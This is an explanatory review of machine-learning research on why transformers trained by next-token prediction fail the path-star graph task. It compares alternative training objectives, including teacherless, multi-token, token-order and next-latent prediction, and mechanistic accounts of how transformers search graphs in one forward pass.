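On the smallest graphs, a model could in principle have succeeded by memorising where the leading node appears in the list for each order of the edges, ignoring the labels. These graphs have eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders, so a training set of 200,000 examples contains each order about five times. The results show no sign that any model memorised the orders in this way.

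On their own, the models went wrong at the leading node, which they predicted with about chance accuracy. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct leading node, GPT-Mini completed the path almost every time, even on arms of 40 nodes, so the failure isn't due to accumulating errors.

The researchers also gave the models a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as if it were the correct leading node. In the example, they might give the model 7 and then 3 when the goal is 8. A model that follows the cheat would continue with 6 and 0, which lead away from the goal. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models continued along the given arm to its end between 95.9% and 100% of the time.

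This shows that the models had learned to follow edges reliably, but it is weaker evidence that they hadn't learned to plan. No path leads from node 3 to node 8, so once a model is on node 3, it might continue along the arm even if it could plan. The chance-level accuracy on the leading node is better evidence. On graphs with 20 arms, all three models scored 0.0% on this test. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-2 Large's 3.5% accuracy on whole paths, because it must have followed an arm correctly each time it got a whole path right.

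Other researchers have since found the same failure. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50%, the chance level, at every data size and model size tested. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan et al., 2025) also reproduced the chance-level results.

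On the path-star task, a program added after training could correct the model's failure, although Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no such program can correct this kind of failure. The program could repeatedly sample paths from the model and reject any that didn't end at 8. With three arms, it would need about three attempts on average. But the program would then be doing the search, and this approach would quickly become impractical if a problem required many uncertain choices in a row.

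### Reversing the path and hiding the answer

If the cheat causes the failure by removing feedback the models need, they should do better when training preserves that feedback. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by changing the training in two ways, using the same kinds of graph.

In one variant of the task, the model had to write the path backwards, as 8, 1, 5, 7. It still trained with teacher forcing and could still find each node from the one before it. But here, looking up the next edge is the correct solution and no node requires planning, because only one edge leads into each node on the way back to the centre.

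The other change, teacherless training, kept the path in its original order but hid the correct answer by replacing its nodes with copies of a meaningless placeholder token. The model therefore had to predict nodes 5, 1 and 8 from only the graph, the start and the goal. During testing, it also saw placeholders instead of its own output. Teacherless training is a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once.

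| Arms × nodes per arm | Reversed: GPT-Mini | Reversed: GPT-2 Large | Reversed: Mamba | Teacherless: GPT-Mini | Teacherless: GPT-2 Large | Teacherless: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 10 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 20 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
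| 10 × 5 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| 20 × 5 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained to write the path in reverse succeeded in almost every setting, so they could read the list of edges and learn to follow them backwards. However, writing the path backwards takes one lookup per token, much like a chain of thought, while writing it forwards requires the model to do all the lookups before it produces the leading node. The reversed results therefore don't show that a model can learn to solve the original task in a single forward pass.

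The teacherless results do show this, at least for some graphs. GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph shapes almost perfectly, including the ten-arm graph, on which it scored 10.3% with teacher forcing. When it predicts the leading node, it has no information beyond the prompt, so it must have identified the correct arm internally.

The order in which the model learned the nodes also fits the explanation. On graphs with five arms, its accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal and last for the leading node. In the example, this would mean learning to find 1 from 8 before 5 from 1. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the experiment. The model learned to work backwards without being told to, because each node it learned to find made the next one easier to learn.

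Teacherless training often failed because many of the models couldn't fit even the training data. These models scored zero, rather than the 1/d that teacher forcing gives on a graph with d arms, because they hadn't learned to follow an arm at all. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graphs, and Mamba never succeeded. GPT-2 Large is bigger than GPT-Mini and was also pretrained on text, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or pretraining made the difference.

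Teacherless training worked on some graphs, which is good evidence that teacher forcing caused the failure there, because the model and the task were the same. The evidence is weaker for the graphs where it didn't work. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, for example, the task might be too hard for these models to learn in a single pass even without the cheat.

Part of the argument is that the leading node is hard to learn without supervision from the later ones. GPT-2 Large stayed at chance when Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained it on the leading node alone. But *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) found that a small transformer could learn the leading node alone when the arms had three edges, as in the example, though not when they had four, the shortest length in the 2024 tests.

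Huang and colleagues also tested the explanation by replacing the path-star graph with a binary tree. The path in a binary tree branches at every step, so knowing the previous node leaves two possible next nodes instead of one. Next-token training improved on these trees with more data or a larger model, which it had not done on the path-star graphs. We would expect this if the cheat were the obstacle. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must help in some way besides removing the cheat.

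Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) supports the view that the cheat absorbs all the supervision except on the leading node, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings.

### Does the argument apply to stories?

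Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects story writing. In one of their examples, Alex and Bob are friends trying to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly betrays Alex, who defeats him. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent who lost on purpose, and he tells Alex secrets that help him defeat the king. A writer would have to plan this revelation before writing the betrayal, just as a model has to find node 1 before it can choose node 5.

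With teacher forcing, a model trained on this story is given the betrayal and most of Bob's confession before it has to predict the resolution. It might learn to predict the resolution from these clues without learning that the betrayal was meant to set it up. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary conflicts and then resolve them with contrived endings, however many stories it was trained on. They say that this is difficult to test and that they don't know whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

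The failure would probably be less complete in stories than in graphs. The cheat predicts the later nodes of a path perfectly because each has only one possible successor. In a story, many things could happen next, so earlier events rarely determine the ending, and learning to predict it can still teach the model something about how stories fit together. Nagarajan makes a similar point in an online *FAQ*, acknowledging that the striking failure depends on the graph's arms not branching, whereas language does branch.

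Ordinary text also contains planning problems of many sizes, from a joke that may set up its punchline one sentence ahead to a novel that may prepare its ending over several chapters. The path-star experiments used arms of a single length, so the models had no easier cases to learn from. Nagarajan expects in the *FAQ* that models would solve the task if the training data mixed graphs of different complexity.

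Models trained mainly by next-token prediction do plan ahead, at least when writing rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model often wrote a different line ending in "habit".

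*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the activations at the end of the first line affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that activations at the line break predict the coming rhyme, mainly in larger models.

These results rule out the broad claim that next-token training can't teach a model to plan. They don't settle the conjecture about stories, because a rhyme is much easier to plan than a plot. The first line determines the sound of the rhyme, whereas the writer of a plot twist has to invent the backstory. The words just before a rhyme also usually allow several endings, so the model still has a reason to learn from the first line. A story's resolution might follow more directly from the confession that precedes it, which would give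 the model less reason to learn from earlier text.

Next-token training could also be inefficient without failing completely. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-Mini learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. In addition problems, the leading digits of the answer give some information about the later ones, but not enough to determine them, so any cheat is only partial.

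*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on artificial tasks that are closer to creative writing. Some required the model to find new connections in a graph of knowledge, as people do when they make up a pun or an analogy, and others required it to construct new patterns. Next-token training led the models to memorise too much, while multi-token methods produced more varied and original answers. Unlike the path-star task, these tasks allow many right answers, but they are still far simpler than writing a story. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same novels, one with each method, and compare how well the early chapters they write prepare for the endings.

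## Which changes make the path-star task learnable?

Researchers have found many ways to get transformers to learn the path-star task, but they disagree about why transformers fail without these changes. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training with teacher forcing. Arvid Frydenlund blames the task's design in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). If Frydenlund is right, the failure may reveal little about next-token prediction on other kinds of data.

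### Too much supervision

Frydenlund counts everything a model receives in training as supervision, including the list of edges, the revealed part of the path and the choice of graphs. In the earlier example, where the correct path is 7, 5, 1, 8, once node 5 is revealed, the model can find node 1 from the edge 5→1 in the prompt, which makes the Clever Hans cheat possible. Frydenlund calls this supervision adulteration, meaning that extra information spoils the existing supervision.

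The model then doesn't benefit from subtask decomposition, which means learning a hard problem through easier versions of it. Finding node 1 from the goal would be good practice for finding node 5, but the original task never requires it. The original task also includes no easier graphs to practise on, because every arm has the same length.

Both sides therefore agree that the cheat's only direct harm is using up supervision the model needs. When Frydenlund trained models to predict only the leading node, which leaves no cheat to learn, none of the 11 runs succeeded at any of the four graph sizes in the 2024 paper. The two sides disagree about the remedy. Frydenlund argues that any source of easier subproblems will work, even if the model still learns the cheat.

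### Changing the task

For the 2025 paper, Frydenlund used a very small transformer with 8 layers, 2 attention heads, vectors of 64 numbers and about 0.4 million weights. Each model was trained from scratch on up to 100 million newly generated graphs. The graphs had two to five arms, each with 5 to 15 nodes including the centre. For most settings, Frydenlund trained five models from different random starting points. A run counted as a success if the model got more than 95% of whole paths right.

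This setup was already easier than the original. It used only as many labels as the graph had nodes, and it named the goal before listing the edges, so the model could use the goal while processing them. Even so, all 40 runs without further changes failed, including those on graphs with only nine nodes.

One successful change was hiding parts of the correct path during training. If a placeholder replaces node 5, the model can't find node 1 by following an edge out of node 5, so it has to use the edge into node 8. Frydenlund also replaced some nodes with random ones from the graph, which trains the model not to rely on the previous node. Both are standard ways to add noise to training data. Unlike in teacherless training, some correct nodes stay visible, so the model can still use the cheat to predict the nodes that follow them.

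Another change was to the order of the edges. When the edges are in random order, 5→1 may come before or after 1→8. Because tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the model needs a different way to connect the two edges in each case. Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in order from the centre outwards but interleaved the arms, so a list might begin 7→3, 7→5, 3→6, 5→1. An earlier version kept each arm in one block, but that put the leading node at a fixed distance before the end of its arm, so a model could find it by counting.

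Frydenlund also mixed in easier questions. In one version, the goal could be any node on the arm after the centre, though the model still had to write the whole arm. Finding node 5 takes one lookup if the goal is node 1 and none if the goal is node 5. Mixing graphs with shorter and longer arms gives the same kind of practice, as Nagarajan had expected. Varying only the number of arms didn't help, presumably because it doesn't shorten the search. Frydenlund also trained models on graphs whose arms forked again, where each fork is like a small path-star task, and then tested them on ordinary path-star graphs.

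The most successful change added a second objective, so it wasn't strictly next-token prediction. At every step, the model had to rank the remaining nodes of the path by how soon they would appear, and rank all of them above the nodes on other arms. At node 7, for example, it should give node 5 the highest score, then node 1, then node 8. For each pair of nodes, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (score of the node that should rank higher − score of the other node))

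If node 5 scores 2.0 and node 1 scores 1.4, the loss for that pair is 0.4, and it falls to zero once node 5 scores at least 1 higher than node 1. The model has to use information beyond the next edge to rank nodes 1 and 8 correctly while still at node 7.

The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded with each change. For mixed lengths, the column gives the longest arm length in the mix, and the test used the same mix.

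| Change | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 nodes | 2 arms of 7 nodes | 5 arms of 7 nodes | 2 arms of 9 nodes | 3 arms of 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hidden and replaced nodes | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Each arm's edges in order | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Varied goals | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixed arm lengths | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
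| Forking arms | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Ranking future nodes | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Every method got worse as the arms became longer or more numerous. Ranking succeeded in all five runs with three arms of 12 nodes, but in only three runs with four such arms and in none with five. The five runs with five arms all beat chance by more than 10 percentage points, so some might have succeeded with more training. Combining changes can help. Hiding nodes never worked on five arms of nine nodes, but three of the five runs succeeded when Frydenlund also kept each arm's edges in order.

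Success also depended on details unrelated to planning. *The Belief State Transformer* reports that varying the goal didn't work. On arms of five nodes, Frydenlund got 16 successes in 20 runs with the easier setup, but only three in 20 after returning to the original one, with a fixed training set, 100 possible labels and the goal stated after the edges in the prompt. A researcher who tried the original setup only once or twice would probably have concluded that varied goals don't work.

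### Does training have to prevent the cheat?

Frydenlund is right that a model can learn the task even when it can still cheat by predicting each later node from the one before it. Varied goals, mixed lengths and ordered edges all leave this cheat available, yet models learned to choose the right arm. With ordered edges, accuracy on the leading node rose while accuracy on the later nodes stayed the same, which suggests that the models kept using the cheat for the rest of the path.

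But varying the goals or mixing the lengths leaves the cheat in place. Each graph still has only one node that the model can't predict by cheating, so the model probably learns little from most of the path about finding the right arm. Frydenlund suggests this may explain the limited success of these two methods.

These results also don't rule out teacher forcing as a cause of the original failure. Even a fixed-size graph contains easier subproblems, which teacher forcing lets the model skip. GPT-2 Large solved most graph sizes once Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the path, but hiding the path both prevents the cheat and restores the subproblems, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

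Frydenlund's stronger claim, that a model needs subtask decomposition to learn the task, is less well supported. Keeping each arm's edges in order let models learn the task on small graphs, although it adds no obvious easier subproblem. Frydenlund acknowledges that it is unclear how the models learn in this case, and that nobody has explained why decomposition should be necessary.

A failed experiment gives a better idea of what makes the task hard. Before writing the path, the model had to list each leading node with the end of its arm, or each end followed by its leading node. Once it had written a leading node, it only had to follow that arm to its end, without choosing between arms. Models learned which nodes were leading nodes and which were ends, but usually matched them at random, and only four of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an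 arm, not planning. A model that traces an arm to choose its first move is still searching, in the sense used here, but the difficulty seems to lie in chaining several lookups without writing them down, as it does in multi-hop questions.

### Changing what the model predicts

Other researchers kept the same task and changed the training objective. In the usual form of multi-token prediction, a model has several output heads on top of shared layers, and each head predicts a token a different distance ahead. At node 7, one head predicts node 5, the next predicts node 1, and so on. The extra heads don't receive node 5 as input, so the model can't find node 1 just by following an edge from node 5. After training, the model uses only the first head and generates one token at a time.

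In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue that predicting exact tokens far ahead is too hard to be a good training aid. They propose token-order prediction, in which one extra output layer scores every possible token by how soon it will next appear. A token that next appears d positions ahead has a target score of W − d, where W is the length of the window the method searches. If the path continues from node 7 to nodes 5, 1 and 8, a window of four tokens gives those nodes scores of 3, 2 and 1. The method converts these scores to proportions of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and trains the model to match them. This is similar to Frydenlund's ranking objective, though Zuhri and colleagues designed it for ordinary text.

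They compared these objectives on 8-layer transformers, using 300,000 training graphs with 30 possible labels. They also tested a version of multi-token prediction based on DeepSeek-V3's, in which each later head also receives the correct tokens before the one it has to predict.

| Objective | 3 arms of 3 nodes | 3 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 3 nodes | 5 arms of 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
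| Two tokens | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Four tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek version | 100% | 33.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only token-order prediction solved the largest graph. The DeepSeek version stayed at chance on both graphs with five-node arms, perhaps because its later heads can use the cheat again once they receive the correct earlier nodes.

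The Belief State Transformer and next-latent prediction both aim to give the model a belief state, a summary of the text so far that contains everything useful for predicting the rest. The Belief State Transformer has two encoders, one reading forwards from the start of the text and the other backwards from the end, with a gap between them. It learns to predict the first and last tokens of the gap, so it is also trained to work backwards.

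In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead train a transformer to predict its own next vector. A small extra network takes the transformer's final vector at node 7 and the correct next node, 5, and predicts the vector the transformer will produce at node 5. That vector determines what the transformer predicts after node 5. The small network doesn't receive the list of edges, so it can predict accurately only if the vector at node 7 already contains information about what follows node 5.

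In tests with the original 200,000 training graphs and 100 labels, next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of graphs with two arms of 10 nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two sizes but began to fail on the third. Its developers had reported better results with only 50 labels and a constant supply of new graphs, which Teoh and colleagues consider an easier test. The Belief State Transformer also trained less than a third as fast as next-latent prediction in a speed test on ordinary text.

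Several studies include graphs with five arms of five nodes, but their results for multi-token prediction differ widely:

| Study | Training graphs | Next-token accuracy | Multi-token accuracy | Another objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan, GPT-2 Large | 200,000 | 19.4% | 99.0% (teacherless) | Not tested |
| Zuhri and colleagues | 300,000 | 0.1% | 19.5% (four tokens) | 100% (token order) |
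| Huang and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 20% | 100% (three tokens) | Not tested |

Differences in training probably explain much of this. Huang and colleagues used more than three times as many graphs as Zuhri and colleagues, and a learning rate at least ten times lower. Their settings work out to about 39,000 weight updates, compared with about 7,300 for Zuhri's. A next-token model that had learned only the cheat would score about 20%, so the 0.1% suggests that Zuhri's next-token model couldn't even follow an arm reliably on new graphs. Zuhri's comparison shows that token-order prediction works under conditions where the other objectives fail. It doesn't show that multi-token prediction can't solve graphs of this size.

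### How predicting the goal teaches a model to work backwards

In April 2026, Huang and colleagues gave a mathematical account of why multi-token prediction helps. They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two arms of three nodes, where finding the leading node takes a single backward lookup. In one of their examples, the prompt lists four edges, then the goal and then the start:

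3→7, 6→0, 7→2, 3→6; goal 0, start 3

The answer is 3, 6, 0. The model can find node 6 in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each position that matters copies the token just before it. The last position, which contains the start node 3, picks up the goal, 0. The 0 in the edge 6→0 picks up 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for another 0 in the prompt, finds the one in 6→0, and reads the 6 stored there.

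With two-token prediction, the second head must predict the goal, which is always one place before the last position. In the simplified model, this head reads directly from the first layer, so its errors train that layer to look one place back, regardless of what the second layer is doing. Once the first layer does this, the second layer only has to learn to match the two 0s.

Next-token training lacks this separate signal. At the last position, the model must predict node 6, and the error reaches the first layer only through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. Node 6 appears in the list of edges but never just before the last position, which always holds the goal. Huang and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the first layer therefore learns to attend less to the goal, although the solution requires attending to it.

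The proof makes strong assumptions. It fixes many of the weights, trains the two layers one after the other, and has the second head read directly from the first layer, which wouldn't happen in a standard model. So Huang and colleagues also examined a standard 8-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes. When choosing the leading node, the model trained to predict three tokens attended mostly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4. The next-token model attended mostly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8, and got 97% of its training graphs right but only 20% of new ones, so it had largely memorised its training set. These patterns fit the theory, but attention to the goal doesn't prove that the model traces the arm back one node at a time, which activation patching could test.

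Huang and colleagues' experiment with binary trees supports their view that multi-token prediction does more than remove the cheat. But it doesn't settle the dispute with Frydenlund, because a tree also contains easier subproblems. A fork near the goal takes fewer lookups to resolve than one near the start, so next-token training may have done better on trees because the model practiced on the easier forks, and not only because the cheat was gone.

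A tree of fixed shape allows only a finite number of problems, so Huang and colleagues warn that a large enough next-token model with enough data might memorise them all. They therefore consider the comparisons with less data or smaller models more informative.

### What success on a small graph can refute

Frydenlund's models succeeded on a nine-node graph with several changes that kept both next-token prediction and teacher forcing. One success is enough to refute the claim that a transformer can't learn this kind of search through next-token training. These successes don't refute the narrower claim that next-token training fails on the original task, which Frydenlund's own 40 failed runs support.

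A method that works on a small graph may not work on larger ones. The largest graph that any of these methods solved reliably was the 43-node graph with seven arms of seven nodes. Frydenlund suspects that more varied graphs would give models better practice, but notes that other researchers found similar problems with scale on more general graphs.

Success on graphs doesn't show how much next-token training holds models back on other tasks, because the gain from changing it varies by task. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding values that satisfy many conditions at once, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by predicting seven tokens instead of one. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

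The gains on ordinary text are smaller still. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and found that next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on a set of language benchmarks from 58.8% to at most 59.2%. Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that token-order prediction beat next-token training on seven of nine benchmarks. But the largest gain, from 24.3% to 30.9%, was on trivia questions, which mainly test recall. The score rose by about two percentage points on one set of mathematics problems and fell by about one on another.

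Most of these language benchmarks don't require much planning, so they could miss a real improvement. Frydenlund advises against using the path-star task to compare planning methods, because a method may do well by overcoming a difficulty specific to the task.

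## How can a transformer search a graph in one forward pass?

To pick the right arm of a path-star graph, a transformer must link the goal to the start before it writes its first node. It has a fixed number of layers to do this, so how far it can search depends on its method. Researchers who reverse-engineered small transformers trained on graphs found two methods. In one, the model starts at the goal and follows one edge back per layer. In the other, the model keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph and merges these sets in each layer, which can double the distance they cover each time.

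### Following edges and merging sets

In the eight-edge path A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I, A is the start and I is the goal. A model that works back from I finds H in one layer, G in the next, and so on. It needs seven lookups in a row to reach B, the node it has to choose.

In a model that merges sets, each node's set starts with only the next node, so A's set contains B and B's set contains C. The first merge adds B's set to A's, which then extends to C. The model does this for all the other nodes at the same time, so C's set now extends to E. The second merge adds C's set to A's, and the third adds E's.

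| | Furthest node in A's set | Furthest node in C's set | Furthest node in E's set | Reach in edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | B | D | F | 1 |
| After one merge | C | E | G | 2 |
| After two merges | E | G | I | 4 |
| After three merges | I | I | I | 8 |

A fourth merge would cover 16 edges and a fifth 32. But the model must compute what every node can reach, even though the question is about only one start and one goal.

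### Working back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, 2024) found the first method in a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters. They trained it by ordinary next-token prediction on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes each. The prompt listed the edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal, which was always a leaf (a node with no children). The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. As with Huang and colleagues' binary trees, next-token training may have worked because the forks near the goal gave the model easier practice.

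Suppose the tree contains the path 7 → 5 → 1 → 8 and the goal is 8. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of node 1 in the edge 5 → 1 also holds node 5. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In the second layer, an attention head finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies its start, node 1, to the last position. A head in the third layer then finds the edge that ends in 1 and copies node 5. Brinkmann and colleagues call these "deduction heads". Each layer after the first can go back one edge, so a model with L layers can go back L − 1 edges, which is five for this six-layer model.

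To test this account, they replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that shared the node the head was supposed to find, such as the node two edges above the goal. If the head does only what the account predicts, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

On longer paths, the model also works back from other nodes in the tree. It stores the results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as the commas in the prompt. If the last position holds B → C → G and a comma holds A → E → B, the model can join the two at B. Replacing these stored pieces with pieces from another tree hardly changed the model's predictions for paths of up to five edges but changed them considerably for longer ones.

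The model also has a fallback heuristic that rules out some wrong choices without finding a route. In its last two layers, it raises the probability of the current node's children that have children of their own. This helps because the next node can't be a leaf if the goal is more than one step away. The heuristic works particularly well on long paths, since in a tree of only 16 nodes a long path leaves few nodes for side branches. The 99.7% accuracy is therefore partly due to this heuristic.

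The circuit may also depend on the prompt format, which used different tokens for the same node at the start and end of an edge. The analysis covered only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order.

### Merging reachable sets

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to choose the next node on a route through a directed graph without loops. They measure the difficulty of each problem by its lookahead. If P is the path from the start to the goal, and the S paths are the other paths from the start that don't meet P again, then

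lookahead = min(length of P, length of the longest S)

The lookahead is a minimum because a model can choose correctly either by finding the goal or by ruling out the alternatives. If the goal is ten edges away but every wrong turn dead-ends after one edge, the lookahead is one.

The study compared three kinds of training graph. In naive graphs, edges join nodes more or less at random, and the lookahead is usually one or two. Star graphs are path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms. Balanced graphs are each built to have a chosen lookahead, and every lookahead is equally common. To make one with a lookahead of 10, a program builds a ten-edge path from the start to the goal and adds wrong branches that are at least as long. It then adds a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with random connections. Without these additions, the start would be the only node with no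 incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one, a pattern that a model might exploit.

The main experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on 883 million examples, with up to 41 nodes per graph. The model had no causal mask, which normally stops tokens from attending to later ones, so each token could use information from anywhere in the list of edges. The table shows the model's accuracy on new graphs.

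| Training graphs | Naive graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 15 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 93% | 26% | 51% | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% | 49% |

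The model trained on naive graphs fell from near-perfect accuracy at a lookahead of 4 to about chance at 5. Based on how the balanced graphs are generated, a random choice of branch would be right about a quarter of the time at a lookahead of 5. From a lookahead of 14 onwards, 41 nodes leave room for only two long branches, so a random choice would be right about half the time. That explains why the naive model seems to improve on harder problems. It also means the 67% in the last row is not far above chance.

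The model trained on star graphs learned to solve them almost perfectly, unlike the models in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. It predicted only the first step, so there were no later nodes it could predict using a shortcut, and its training graphs included both short and long arms. It also trained on far more examples and had no causal mask. Any of these differences could have helped.

### What the models computed

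To find out how the models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time and noted which changes affected the prediction or other important weights. They then replaced nodes in the prompt, or removed information about a token's position, to see what each important weight depended on. Finally, they kept only the attention steps that formed an unbroken chain from the prompt to the answer. They applied this method to 2,000 inputs.

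An input counted as explained by path merging if such a chain carried information from every node on the correct path to the position where the model gives its answer. In the model trained on all the balanced graphs, 92% to 99% of inputs met this criterion, depending on the lookahead, compared with at most 5% in an untrained model.

This is good evidence that the trained models merge sets, but weaker evidence that merging determines their answers. The model trained on naive graphs got only 26% of problems with a lookahead of 5 right, even though the method found path merging in 88% of inputs at that lookahead. Information about the whole path can evidently reach the final position without leading to the correct answer.

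The merging was also less efficient than it could have been. In the model trained on all the balanced graphs, only 69% to 86% of the merges used the largest sets available at that layer. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 that always merged the largest sets would need four merges to cover 12 edges. Four merges can cover 16 edges, so its accuracy should not fall at a lookahead of 15. Saparov and colleagues point out that the model did not need to learn the most efficient merges, because its six layers were more than the training problems required.

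### How far can a given number of layers reach?

Merging can do better than doubling. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that decides which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. They prove that L layers are enough if the graph's diameter is at most

3ᴸ

The diameter here is the length of the longest shortest path between any two connected nodes. Let A be a table with a row and a column for each node, containing a 1 where two nodes are neighbours or the same node and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying A by itself gives A², which has a positive entry for every pair of nodes within two edges of each other. A³ has a positive entry for every pair within three edges.

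An attention layer multiplies its input by itself twice. It first compares the vectors of every pair of positions to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to combine the vectors. If the vectors are the rows of A, the comparison gives A² and the combination gives A³. In terms of sets, two nodes match if their sets overlap, which can happen when they are up to two edges apart. Each node then receives the other's set, which extends its reach to three edges. The second layer extends the reach from three edges to nine, so two layers would cover the eight-edge path.

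| Layers | Working back from the goal | Doubling, after one layer to prepare the edges | Limit in the simplified transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 edge | 2 edges | 9 edges |
| 6 | 5 edges | 32 edges | 729 edges |
| 12 | 11 edges | 2,048 edges | 531,441 edges |

Ye and colleagues also prove that the limit is exact if no weight is negative, because for any such weights there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the model fails. When they trained models without this restriction, two-layer models were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine edges apart and three-layer models for pairs up to 27 edges apart, but neither was reliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine edges.

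The comparison in the table favours the simplified transformer, which receives each node's complete list of neighbours instead of assembling it from separate edges. Its task is also different. In an undirected graph, knowing which nodes are connected isn't enough to choose the first step, because every neighbour of the start can reach the goal, even if only by going back through the start. Even so, the theorem suggests that a dozen layers provide enough depth, in principle, for any graph that would fit in a prompt.

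### Why the algorithm is hard to learn

Training often produces a simpler rule. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it correctly classified almost every pair of nodes as connected or not in new graphs of the same kind. But it almost never got every pair right in graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though connected nodes in those graphs are at most nine edges apart. The model had learned to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many edges, which is usually true in random graphs.

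Ye and colleagues trace this rule to training pairs that are connected but more than 3ᴸ edges apart. The model can't connect such pairs by merging, so it can only get them right by guessing from the number of edges. Separate groups of nodes discourage the rule, because guessing there gives wrong answers. Under certain assumptions, including random graphs and no negative weights, they prove that the rule disappears if the penalty for wrong guesses outweighs the reward for right ones. When they removed all training graphs with a diameter above nine, the same transformer also learned to handle the separate chains.

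Removing too many training graphs is also harmful. One-layer models, which can handle a diameter of three, did best overall when their training graphs had diameters up to three but no larger. Saparov's naive graphs contained too few difficult problems, whereas Ye's random graphs contained too many. Both results suggest that training should include problems up to the limit of what the model's depth can handle, though the two studies used different tasks.

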